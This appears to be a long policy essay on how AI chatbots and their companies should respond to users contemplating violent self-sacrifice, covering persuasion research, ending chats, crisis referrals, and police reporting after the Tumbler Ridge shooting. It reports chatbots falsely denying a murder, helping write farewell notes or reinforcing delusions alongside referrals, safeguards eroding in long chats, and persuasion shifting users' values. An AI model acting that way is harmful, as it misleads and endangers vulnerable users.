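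Evidence can count against a factual claim such as "The government staged the attack", but someone who is ready to die may be acting on a value such as "My people's honour is worth more than my life", which evidence can't refute. Encouragingly, Costello and colleagues found that belief fell by an average of 8.0 points among people who called their theory very important to their view of the world. But an important belief isn't necessarily a sacred value, and the volunteers may not have included the most committed believers. Most volunteers also still believed their theory afterwards. In the second experiment, the standard conversation moved 23% of those who had leaned towards belief past the midpoint to disbelief.

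Correcting facts doesn't always change what people support, either. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026), a British experiment with 554 participants, debunking had no significant effect on support for refugees. A conversation designed to build empathy raised support by 3.6 percentage points, and a role play raised it by 9.7. In Rabb and colleagues' study, however, participants who began with a low opinion of Jews thought better of them after the factual conversation. The two studies used different groups, measures and tasks, so comparing them doesn't show which method is better. Even if role play works better, it would be risky for a user like Gavalas, who apparently lost track of what was fictional.

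People on a path toward violent self-sacrifice are usually motivated by both values and factual beliefs. Daniel's love for his brother and his wish for honour are values. He also holds the factual beliefs that everyone in the other country wanted the war and that his death would change something. It therefore seems best for the chatbot to dispute false beliefs that support the killing and leave the underlying values alone. This is an inference from studies of milder beliefs, none of which showed a change in anyone's willingness to die.

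The chatbot also has to get its facts right. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes conversations about the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk. In 34 of them, the AI wrongly denied that he had been murdered. A grieving man who is wrongly told that his brother wasn't murdered would have good reason to stop listening. The chatbot should look up recent events or admit that it doesn't know what happened.

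### Long rebuttal or short listening

A chatbot rarely needs to produce a thousand words of counterevidence. In *Just the Facts*, the short version averaged 588 words per conversation, compared with 1,226 for the standard version, with no detectable loss of effect. In the second experiment, a single tailored message was about 79% as effective as a full conversation.

Listening may still matter in ordinary conversations, even though these results showed no clear link between building rapport and how much people changed their minds, and the shorter replies contained much less rapport-building. The researchers had asked every participant to explain the theory and the reasons for it before the AI began to argue, so the AI already knew what to answer. Otherwise, a chatbot can learn this only by asking. The participants were also taking part in a study, and most stayed to the end, but a user at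 home can close the app as soon as the chatbot starts to lecture.

Listening may do more to keep someone talking than to change his mind. The practical compromise is for the chatbot to ask questions first, then answer one of his claims in a few sentences and see how he responds. If he ignores the answer and returns to how he was humiliated, more facts are unlikely to help, and the chatbot should talk with him about that instead.

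### Ending the chat or staying

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when a user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. After several such chats, the company may pause the user's account (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*). ChatGPT will also give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, whatever the user's reason for asking. OpenAI said the changes would start to appear within weeks.

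There is a reasonable case for ending these conversations and limiting details about past attackers. Safeguards tend to weaken in long conversations, so a chatbot that keeps talking may eventually say something more harmful than ending the conversation would be. Going over the same grievance for hours could also deepen a fixation, and a forced break might interrupt it. Limiting details about past attackers gives less material to someone who wants to imitate them, though it also makes the chatbot less useful to historians.

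Dukić and colleagues object that the user can move to another chatbot, possibly Gab's Arya, by far the riskiest in their test. They argue that in the most serious cases, cutting someone off without further help can amount to "harm deferral rather than harm reduction". Ending the conversation could also do harm itself, because someone who has just admitted a terrible thought for the first time would learn that admitting it leads to rejection, even by a chatbot. If humiliation helped bring him to this point, rejecting him again is a bad idea.

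Ending chats automatically also depends on recognizing fixation, which is easy to confuse with grief, research or fiction. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI hasn't defined the warning signs it will use for its new limits, or said how many chats it has ended. The plan is also hard to reconcile with the rule in OpenAI's Model Spec that a model should never quit a conversation about mental health. By contrast, when Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive chats in August 2025, it told them not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk of harming himself or others.

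Nobody has published a comparison of what users do after a chatbot continues a conversation and after it ends one. On present evidence, continuing looks like the better default, provided that the chatbot limits what it will talk about. It can refuse to role-play or to discuss targets or past attackers, and still talk about Daniel's mother. Ending the chat makes sense when a user wants only practical help with an attack, or when the model has begun to give in to the user's requests and the company can't correct it. Even then, the last message should explain why the chat is ending, tell the user how to reach a person and avoid suggesting that he is beyond help.

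### When persuasion goes too far

A chatbot that can weaken a conspiracy belief could presumably weaken a religious or political one. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that short conversations with a chatbot built to persuade shifted people's moral judgments, and that the shift remained after 14 days. But in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), people with strong views on a spending question were more likely to resist the chatbot, and some hardened their position. Still, a company whose chatbot talks to a billion people has a great deal of power even if it only weakly influences what they hold sacred.

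A chatbot may tell any user that he shouldn't kill people, and it may correct any false claim he uses to justify killing. It goes too far if it tries to make him less devout, change which party he supports, or talk him out of wanting to achieve a caliphate or a white homeland by peaceful means. It can disagree with such views when he asks or when they rest on falsehoods about other people, but changing them shouldn't become a hidden goal of the conversation. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly forbids models from steering users to serve the model's own agenda.

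The hardest case is a man whose theology is his reason for the attack. If the chatbot avoids discussing his religion, it leaves his strongest argument unanswered, and strangers may die as a result. It can tell him what respected scholars in his tradition have written against killing civilians, and suggest that he take the question to a scholar he trusts. It should do the same for a Christian, a Hindu or a secular revolutionary, citing authorities from their own traditions. If a company would be embarrassed to apply its instructions to the majority faith of its customers, it should change them.

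A chatbot that disagrees with Daniel can tell him so at once. This openness is a further safeguard, and it seems to make the chatbot only slightly less persuasive. In *Just the Facts*, people who knew that the AI would try to change their minds changed them nearly as much as those who didn't know. By contrast, most of those who discovered the purpose of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's Facebook messages broke off the conversation.

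## When should a chatbot refer a user to a helpline or a specialist?

In the worked conversation, the chatbot told Daniel to call his mother. It could also have referred him to someone trained for such calls. A referral points or connects a user to human help with his agreement, so a chatbot can offer one on much weaker evidence than a company would need to close an account. But a helpline number in reply to Daniel's first message, about his brother's death, would have sounded like an attempt to get rid of him.

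While Daniel is only grieving, the chatbot might mention a bereavement service if he seems to be alone. Once he confirms that he may die soon, it should offer a crisis line. If he talks about hurting people but has doubts, a service that helps people leave violent movements would suit him better, where one exists. If he might act tonight, he needs emergency services. In each case the chatbot should keep talking to him, because he may ignore the referral. This order is a judgment that nobody has tested.

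### From a phone number to a named contact

A phone number in the reply is the weakest form of referral. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to suggest 988 in the United States, Samaritans in Britain and an online directory elsewhere. The user then has to leave the chat, make the call and explain his situation from the beginning.

A card on the screen is a little stronger because it can match the user's country and let him call with one tap. Claude's card offers local helplines and, as Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains, a safety plan from Koko, a nonprofit that makes free mental-health tools. The plan takes about five minutes. Once shown, the card does not reappear for about two hours, which is a long time in a crisis. Gemini keeps its helpline option visible for the rest of the conversation, according to Bell and Richardson, and that seems better.

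The chatbot can also help with the first message, which may be the hardest part. A frightened person may not think to ask for a draft, so the chatbot could offer Daniel one, such as "I'm not all right tonight. Can you stay on the phone with me?"

In a live transfer, the chatbot would stay with the user until a counsellor answered, and would pass on a summary if the user agreed. None of the three large companies describes such a service. The closest features are Gemini's "one-touch" buttons and a feature that Common Sense Media (2026) found in Claude that lets users call or text 988 from the platform.

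The strongest form of referral is to a contact whom the user has named in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a system in which an adult user nominates another adult, who has a week to accept. If an automated system later detects a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send the alert.

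| Form of referral | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number in the reply | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Card with helplines | Yes, by location | Yes, by location, with a safety plan | Yes, with buttons to call, text or chat |
| Help with the first message | Suggested openings for a Trusted Contact | A sample opening line on the help page | Only if the user asks |
| Live transfer | None announced | None announced | None announced |
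| Contact named in advance | Yes, for self-harm | None announced | None announced |

ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature might save a user's life, but only if they set it up while well enough to plan. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) warns that setting it up may be difficult for someone in crisis. A user drawn to a violent cause might also choose a friend who supports it.

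Chatbots do not always use the simpler forms either. Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks* reports a 2025 study in which general-purpose chatbots failed to refer simulated teenagers to suitable help in about a quarter of conversations, and companion chatbots did worse. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports that, in newer research, chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to mention resources.

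A referral also can't make up for harmful help in the same reply. The nonprofit Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users who were suicidal, psychotic or manic, according to Axios' *Study* (2026). Transluce found that models increasingly urged the user to seek support while also helping with a farewell note or reinforcing a delusion in the same reply. A user like Daniel could get a helpline number above a well-written statement for his family to read after the attack.

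Companies built nearly all of these protections for suicide and self-harm. Northeastern University's *For most mental health conditions, AI remains a liability, research finds* says that companies have not extended them to most other conditions, including bipolar disorder, in which a manic episode can give someone a sense of mission. A few newer measures deal with danger to others. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, describes measures that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people toward help, but these target child abuse, not attacks. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, reports that OpenAI will tell parents with a linked account when their child breaks its rules on violence. The teenager has no say in this, so it isn't a referral in the sense used here.

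### ThroughLine

The local helplines that ChatGPT and Claude list come from ThroughLine, a small New Zealand company that Google has also hired. When the AI company's system detects a possible crisis, ThroughLine matches the user with a nearby service. Free Malaysia Today's *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism*, a Reuters report from April 2026, says ThroughLine maintains a constantly checked network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

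ThroughLine's *For Trust & Safety Teams* advertises coverage of 24 crisis topics, including eating disorders, sexual assault and scams. ThroughLine averages about nine helplines per country, so many countries must lack a specialist line for most of those topics, and users there will get a general one. ThroughLine also sells FirstStep, an AI guide that asks a user what is wrong, tries to recognize coded or indirect language, and suggests a helpline or a self-help tool.

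Taylor told Reuters he wanted ThroughLine to cover violent extremism too. ThroughLine was in talks with the Christchurch Call, which would advise it on building a tool. The tool would probably combine a chatbot for people who show signs of extremism with referrals to mental-health services. Taylor said it would rely on "the correct experts" and not on the general text from which large models learn. The tool was in testing and had no release date.

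No launch seems to have followed by early December 2026. ThroughLine's website doesn't list extremism among its topics, and in November Jankowicz described the Elevate benchmark as the Christchurch Call's latest contribution. The first version may not reach chatbot users. Galen Lamphere-Englund, a counterterrorism adviser who represented the Call, hoped to offer it to gaming forum moderators and parents.

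Henry Fraser, an AI researcher at Queensland University of Technology, supported the idea but told Reuters that its success may depend on the follow-up and on the services to which people are referred. A tool like this can refer a man to a counsellor without anyone checking whether he called or whether the counsellor knew how to help him. Taylor had not decided whether follow-up would include alerts to the authorities, and was wary of provoking the behaviour the tool is meant to prevent. That decision will affect who uses the tool, because someone who would accept a counsellor may refuse one who might report him.

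### How many people take up the offer

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have apparently never published the share of users who contact a helpline after a chatbot refers them to one. Casey (2026), in *Helpline spunout.ie reports rise in AI chatbot referrals of young people*, shows that some do. The Irish messaging service Spunout has seen more young people arrive from chatbots, and they tend to be more distressed than its other users and take longer to calm down. This may be because chatbots refer only the most serious cases, or refer them late. Calculating the share of young people who follow a referral would also require knowing how many saw one and ignored it.

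The most useful experiment came from Koko, the nonprofit behind Claude's safety plan. In 2019 Adam Jaroszewski, Robert Morris and Matthew Nock published a randomized trial with users of Koko's support app whose posts a classifier had marked as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8% said they were "very likely" to use the crisis services the app suggested. The most common objections were that they just wanted to chat and that their thoughts were too intense. Some users, chosen at random, also went through a short exchange meant to overcome these objections. Among users who answered a follow-up some hours later, those who had gone through the exchange were 23% more likely than the others to report having used a crisis service.

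Fewer than half answered the follow-up, so the true gain could be smaller. Even so, after offering a helpline, a chatbot should ask what would put the user off calling. Daniel might say that he isn't suicidal and the counsellor wouldn't understand. The chatbot could then suggest how to explain his situation in the first minute of the call.

People who might harm others seem much harder to refer. The closest parallel is reThink, a chatbot that appeared when someone searched for child sexual abuse images on Pornhub's British site. It suggested Stop It Now, a confidential helpline for people worried about their own behaviour. The IWF, a British charity that works against such images, built the chatbot with the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. Joel Scanlan and colleagues at the University of Tasmania reported in 2024 that it had appeared about 2.8 million times in 18 months. This led to 490 visits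 to the helpline's website and about 68 calls or chats, which is one call or chat for every 41,000 appearances.

That figure understates the interest, because one person could trigger the chatbot many times and some searches were probably innocent. Searches for abuse material on the site also fell during the trial, so the warning may have deterred people who never called. Users of a general-purpose chatbot have already chosen to talk, so more of them might accept a referral. But Koko's users had come looking for support, and a man preparing an attack usually hasn't. The rate at which such men accept a referral could fall anywhere in the wide gap between the two studies' rates.

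### The Redirect Method

People who work to counter extremism have tried something similar with search advertising. Google's sister company Jigsaw and the British firm Moonshot developed the Redirect Method, in which organizers buy ads on phrases that sympathizers of a violent group are likely to search for. In the first pilot, aimed at people attracted to the Islamic State, the ads led to existing videos by clerics, defectors and people who had lived under its rule. The organizers chose videos that didn't look like government messages.

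Over eight weeks, the pilot drew about 320,000 people, who watched roughly half a million minutes of video, or about a minute and a half each. Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein of the RAND Corporation later evaluated an American version aimed at both jihadist and far-right searches. People clicked on its ads about as often as they do on commercial ads, but the data couldn't show how the videos affected anyone's beliefs or behaviour. Some of the people searching were surely students and journalists.

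Linking users to a person tests referral better than linking them to a video. Since 2019, Facebook has shown Americans who search for white-supremacist terms a link to Life After Hate. Moonshot has reported that people searching for violent far-right material clicked on offers of mental-health support more often than a comparison group did. This is promising for chatbots because it suggests that an offer of help can interest people who never asked for a debate. But a click is a very small commitment, and none of these programs has shown that it prevented an attack.

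### Services that don't fit

A suicide line is open all night but may have no procedure for a caller who talks about an attack. Specialists would know what to ask, but there are few. The programs that Muibu and colleagues reviewed were in only 22 countries, and some accept only prisoners. ThroughLine can find some kind of helpline in about eight times as many countries.

Opening hours and staffing vary too. Step Together, in the Australian state of New South Wales, comes close to the kind of service a chatbot would need for referrals. According to Step Together's *Contact us*, family-support case managers answer its calls and chats under a supervisor with experience of violent extremism, callers can stay anonymous, and the service has no ties to law enforcement. But it is open only from nine to five on weekdays, and its helpline is meant for people worried about someone else. According to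 the Victorian Government, the state of Victoria has a voluntary program that provides case managers to people as young as ten.

The police run Britain's ACT Early line. Resilience in Unity notes that specially trained Prevent officers answer it during the day and specialist police officers at other times. A young man in Manchester who rang at eleven at night would reach a specialist police officer. Some parents may want that, but he might hang up, and he might feel tricked if the chatbot hadn't told him who would answer. For people who would rather not talk to ACT Early's officers, its *Our partners* page suggests alternatives such as a teacher, a faith leader or an independent charity.

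In the United States, Parents for Peace has run a free, confidential helpline since 2017, drawing on lessons from suicide hotlines. It is mainly for families, so it would suit Daniel's mother better than Daniel. In Britain, Childline's *Radicalisation and extremism* invites children worried about having extreme views to get in touch. Few other general helplines address the person at risk directly.

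With so few specialists, the chatbot will often have to choose between imperfect options. A crisis line is the better choice for someone who may die within hours, even if the counsellor is prepared only to deal with suicide. Someone in less immediate danger may do better with a person they already trust, provided that person doesn't support the same cause. It would help if ThroughLine recorded which crisis lines accept callers who are thinking of hurting others, so that chatbots could avoid referring these users to counsellors who have never had such a call.

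### Who will learn what

A user deciding whether to call needs to know what the counsellor will see. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* says the company does not share conversations with helplines or monitor calls to them, and Anthropic makes similar promises about helplines and Koko on its help page. A Trusted Contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way and receives no transcript. This protects the user's privacy, but he has to tell the whole story again, and a counsellor who hears only part of it may miss the danger to others.

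The help pages are less clear about what happens to the conversation. Anthropic promises that using the resources won't affect a user's account, but it doesn't promise that about the messages that triggered the card. A user who has described an attack could easily think the promise covers those messages too, when they may reach company reviewers and, in some cases, the police.

Helplines also limit confidentiality. They may involve emergency services if they believe that someone is in immediate danger, and Spunout says it does so when it can't calm a person down. The chatbot can explain this briefly before the user calls: "This line is run by police officers. They can't see our chat. Staff at the company that runs me may read it, and they can contact the police if they think someone is in danger." Some users will then decide not to call. A company that hides this information may persuade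 a few more to call, but it will lose the trust of those who find out later.

### Laws on crisis referral

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires any company that runs a companion chatbot to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, the protocol must include a notice that refers users to a suicide hotline or crisis text line if they express suicidal thoughts or mention self-harm. Companies must publish the protocol, and people harmed by a violation can sue. New York has required similar referrals since November 2025.

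Neither law requires a referral when a user threatens someone else. A man who says that he will die in an attack has arguably expressed suicidal thoughts, so the chatbot would have to show him a suicide line. If he says that the police will kill him, the laws might not require the chatbot to do so, and if he hopes to escape, they certainly wouldn't. Anthropic's published protocol has the same gap. Its title closely follows the wording of the California law, so the company may have written down only what the law required.

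An earlier New York bill would also have required a protocol for physical harm to others, but the legislature left that requirement out of the final law. Restoring it would push companies to plan for users who may hurt others. It might also lead companies to show the same suicide hotline to everyone who sounds violent, because in most places they would have nothing better to offer.

The laws differ in which chatbots they cover. California's definition of a companion chatbot covers systems that can meet a user's social needs, which could include ChatGPT. An industry group has called this definition too broad and asked legislators to use New York's in a new bill. A narrower definition could leave out the general-purpose chatbots that people like Daniel are most likely to use.

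From July 2027, companies will have to report to California each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots issued. These figures will be the first of their kind, but they will only count notices shown to users. A company could double its total by setting its classifier to flag more conversations, even if no more people reached a counsellor.

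## When should a company alert the police?

A user can ignore a helpline number, but he can't refuse a police report and may not know about it until officers arrive. A company therefore needs much stronger evidence to report a user than to suggest a helpline. The threshold for reporting became a public question in February 2026, after a teenager committed a mass shooting. OpenAI had banned the teenager's ChatGPT account eight months earlier but had not told the police.

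### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a user in Canada. Over several days she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some urged the company's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided not to. OpenAI banned the account but concluded that her messages did not show a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others, which was its test for reporting a user to the police.

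OpenAI has confirmed the ban and its reasoning, and that it considered telling the police. The description of the staff debate comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Journal.

She stayed on ChatGPT after the ban through a second account, according to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols*. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026) reports that the dead included five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack. No political or religious cause has emerged, so the attack probably wasn't violent self-sacrifice. But a company would face the same decision about whether to alert the police if a user did have such a cause.

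Two weeks later, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met senior OpenAI staff and complained that they had presented no substantial new safety measures (Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting*, 2026). The justice minister threatened new legislation (BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). OpenAI then wrote to Solomon that under its new rules it would report the shooter's account to police if it discovered it today, and promised Canadian police a direct contact. Solomon also wanted the company to re-examine messages it had flagged over the past year (The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*). In April, OpenAI's chief executive apologized to the town (Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police*, 2026).

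It is much less certain what ChatGPT wrote to her. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) notes that in September the magazine Mother Jones published alleged exchanges in which the chatbot described violence vividly, but that the magazine did not describe its sources. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce information about her interactions with ChatGPT. OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, and several families are suing the company. Claims about the chatbot's replies remain allegations until a court or regulator examines the logs.

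It is also uncertain whether a report to the police would have prevented the shooting. Police had visited her home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, so they arguably already had more reason to worry than OpenAI did. But they had not read the violent scenarios that OpenAI's staff had seen, and the staff apparently did not know about the guns. A report would at least have given the police both pieces of information. Information was similarly divided among the agencies that dealt with the Southport attacker.

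OpenAI was right, on a strict reading, that no attack was imminent in June 2025, because the attack came eight months later. The weakness of the imminence test is that many attackers brood for a long time before acting. A company that reports only imminent threats will report nothing during the months when other people have the most time to help.

### What the companies say they will do

OpenAI still says it notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Since the shooting, it has explained that its criteria are flexible because a user may be dangerous without specifying a target, means and timing. If the new rules would have led OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar to police in June 2025, either it now interprets "imminent" more loosely or its reviewers would judge the same messages more urgent. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company hasn't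 published the structured criteria its investigators use.

Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to disclose personal data when it decides this is necessary to protect the health and safety of the user or anyone else. Google's allows disclosure that is reasonably necessary to protect the safety of its users or the public. Google also says it may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes it can prevent a death or serious physical harm, and its examples include school shootings and suicide prevention. These clauses permit a report but don't require one, so they would have allowed a company either to send the Tumbler Ridge messages to the police or to keep them internal. They also set no threshold that a user could look up.

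If a company publishes its threshold for alerting the police, a user could try to stay just below it. The company can still publish the principle, for example that it reports serious intent to kill but not hateful opinions, and keep the exact signals private.

### Who reads the conversations

After Matthew Livelsberger's Cybertruck exploded in Las Vegas in January 2025, OpenAI set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator. An automated system monitors users' activity and posts an alert when someone's behavior seems to be growing more alarming, according to *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted by The Star. Trained staff then review what it flags.

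The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. A backlog undermines any test based on imminence, because someone who threatens to act on Friday may have done so before a reviewer reads the message on Monday. OpenAI aims to review its Trusted Contact cases, which concern self-harm, within an hour, and threats to other people need a target at least as short.

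Reviewers also need time to investigate each user. Sean Zadig, the security chief at Yahoo, told the Times that judging a threat requires finding out where the user lives, what he has posted elsewhere and whether he seems able to carry it out. Zadig's team includes people with police experience. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator, thinks a chatbot conversation reveals more about intent than a search query does, but he warns of false positives from novelists, fantasists and researchers testing the chatbot with convincing made-up threats.

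Marple argues that the police, not a company's employees, should decide which threats are credible. The police should make the final decision, because they have the records and the legal powers. But the company has to decide first which cases to refer to them. In the base-rate example, two rounds of checking would still leave about 60,000 harmless people on the company's list each week, more than any police force could assess.

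Reviewing chats reduces users' privacy even when nobody calls the police. OpenAI also has people read chats to improve its models, and Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports from leaked documents that those chats can include sensitive personal information. Users who hear about this may not care whether someone is reading their chats for safety or to improve a model. Companies would find it easier to defend reading private messages for safety if they read fewer of them for other reasons.

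### Two hundred reports in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 police reports, which it calls "law enforcement referrals", between July and September 2026, or about 15 a week. It has 1.2 billion weekly users, so a full year at that rate would mean one report for every 1.5 million users. Britain's Prevent programme receives a report on about one person in 6,000 each year, roughly 250 times as many relative to population. OpenAI evidently does not report every user who says something alarming.

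The number of referrals doesn't show whether OpenAI reported the right people. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that OpenAI did not say which countries or agencies received the reports, how many concerned a threat to a specific person, how many led to an arrest or charge, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI says the reports are helping to disrupt violent plots. To check that, outsiders would need to know what police found in each case, including those where they found nothing. They would also need to know about attackers whom OpenAI had flagged but not reported. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027, but has not committed to publishing any of these numbers.

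It linked to two cases to support its claim. InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), which republishes a BBC investigation, describes the better documented one. A 36-year-old Brazilian farmer had written to ChatGPT for almost two months. Police believe he planned to kill his eight-year-old son, attack other people and then kill himself. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which alerted the Brazilian authorities. Police arrested him on 19 June, a day before they thought he planned to kill the boy.

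A local police chief said that everything the company reported was true. But prosecutors still had not charged the farmer when a court released him after 54 days in jail. The court ordered him to wear an electronic tag and stay away from his son. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot. Brazilian law generally treats a plan as a crime only once someone starts to carry it out, so the lack of a charge doesn't show that the report was a mistake. It is unclear whether the report saved the child's life or led to a man being jailed for an ugly fantasy.

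The second link was to a cyberstalking case in Florida, probably that of a 25-year-old who told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He received eight years' probation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. That is good evidence that the report was useful. However, the Brazilian arrest came before the third quarter began, and the Florida conversation seems to have as well, so neither case helps much in judging the 200.

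Brazilian investigators say OpenAI gave them the farmer's messages without ChatGPT's replies, and the company did not explain why. The replies would show whether the chatbot had calmed him, ignored him or encouraged him. Marple says OpenAI was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could reflect badly on its technology. Whatever OpenAI's reason, a company that reports a user should hand over both sides of the relevant exchange, because otherwise it is deciding what a court may learn about its own product.

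### The therapist's duty

Psychotherapists have faced this choice for half a century. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he meant to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later Poddar killed her. Her parents sued, and in 1976 the Supreme Court of California ruled that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

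California later narrowed the duty by statute. It applies when a patient has told the therapist of a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police. Many American states adopted a similar duty, while others permit a warning but don't require one.

The best-known study of mandatory duties to warn, a 2014 paper by the economist Griffin Edwards, compared states before and after they imposed the duty and found that homicides rose by about 5%. Patients may have stopped confiding in their therapists, or therapists may have avoided patients and questions that could create a duty. But therapists' patients commit only a small share of homicides, so a 5% rise in the total would require an implausibly large increase in homicides by patients. States that imposed the duty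 may also have differed from the rest in ways the study didn't account for. The finding is a reason for caution about mandatory reporting, but it doesn't prove that reporting leads to more deaths.

A company resembles a therapist in that people tell it things they tell nobody else, though it has a verbatim record rather than notes. But the differences outweigh this similarity. A therapist has met the patient, can lose a professional licence, and can respond by arranging another appointment or a hospital bed. A company may not know the user's real name, and its strongest measures are a ban and a police report. The California court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient, because the law doesn't normally make people responsible for what a stranger does. A company that sells a chatbot as a devoted partner would find it awkward to deny such a relationship with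 the user, but courts haven't yet settled the question.

Requiring an identifiable victim works for the Brazilian and Florida cases, where police could protect the one person in danger. It works poorly for violent self-sacrifice, because someone who wants to die for a cause will more often name a kind of person or place, as Daniel did when he said that "some of them" wouldn't come back. A rule for companies should therefore accept a group, building or event as a target.

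The psychologist in the case told the police, but the officers met a calm young man and saw no reason to hold him. A company's report could fail in the same way unless it gives officers enough of the conversation to understand why a reviewer was alarmed.

### What a report can cost

The most immediate danger of alerting the police is their visit, because a clumsy report could lead to officers killing the user. About a fifth of the people in the Washington Post's count of fatal police shootings in the United States had shown signs of mental illness. A person on a path toward violent self-sacrifice may be at greater risk because he may expect or want officers to kill him, as some mass shooters have.

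Not alerting the police doesn't remove the danger of a deadly encounter between them and the user. If he goes through with the attack, he will meet armed police anyway, with frightened people around him. The company can lower the risk by telling the police plainly that he may want to die, and by asking for a crisis team where there is one. If he has talked only of killing himself, a helpline or trusted contact is safer, and the case for sending police is much weaker.

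A mistaken report can do lasting harm to someone who has only written a violent story or lost his temper. OpenAI told the Times that it worries about this because an interrogation can be so distressing. Zadig answers that a company can't know what is happening on the user's end and has an ethical obligation to act on a threat, even if the user didn't mean it. This argument is persuasive when the threat is specific, since police can check it and drop the matter. It is weaker when the threat is vague, because police may keep the record for years, as they do with mistaken Prevent reports. A company should at least correct its report if it later learns the report was wrong.

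Reports may also discourage people from confiding. Many Americans already worry that using the 988 crisis line would bring the police. A user with the same worry about a chatbot could keep quiet or move to a service with no safeguards, and the company would lose its chance to talk him out of violence. Nobody has measured this effect for chatbots. At 15 reports a week, very few users would have reason to fear being reported if they knew the real threshold, so keeping it secret probably frightens more harmless people than the reports do. Geist (2026) argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* for openness from AI companies instead of more reports to the police. A company can be open and still report users, and it would have a better claim to their trust if it published how often it reports people and how often it is wrong.

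The hardest objection to alerting the police concerns abusive governments. A dissident who writes that he is ready to die for his country's freedom might face torture if his details reached its police, and some governments would call him a terrorist whether or not he had mentioned violence. OpenAI's report on the Brazilian farmer went through the FBI. Using an outside agency gives it a chance to stop a bad report, but also makes the result depend on relations between two governments. Yet a bomb in a market kills innocent people under a dictatorship too, and they have the same claim to a warning. A company could warn the intended target directly, or tell a trusted agency abroad without naming the user. Where neither is possible and torture is likely, it should report a user to the local police only for a specific plan to kill that nothing else seems able to stop. It should also publish the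 number of reports by country, except where the number is so small that it could identify the people involved.

### Bans

A ban is a weak substitute for any of this. The user learns that the company has noticed him, and the company can no longer see whether he is getting worse or better. Van Rootselaar still had access to ChatGPT after being banned.

Banning a user who seeks practical help with an attack still makes sense, because otherwise he keeps access to a service he is trying to misuse. But the ban should not end the case. When a user's messages warrant a permanent ban for violence, a senior person should have to decide separately whether anyone outside the company needs to know, and record the reason if the answer is no. Britain now requires something similar before officers can close a repeat Prevent referral.

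### Setting the threshold

Dukić and colleagues recommend a graded system. Companies would have an internal procedure for escalating cases, proportionate ways to calm users and refer them to help when harm is not imminent, and a clear framework for reporting the most serious cases. Limiting police reports to those cases fits the evidence on false positives. The table gives specific tests for each level, which are based on judgment rather than any trial.

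| What the conversation shows | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Grief, anger or praise for martyrs, with no intent to hurt anyone | Nothing outside the conversation |
| A wish to die, with no threat to others | Offer a helpline or a trusted contact |
| Serious intent to harm others and a concrete detail, such as a target or a preparation, but no sign that he will act soon | Have a senior reviewer read his recent conversations within a day, keep the case open and, where the law allows, consult a specialist threat-assessment team |
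| The same, with signs that he may act within days | Report him to the police at once, include the chatbot's replies and say that he may want to die |

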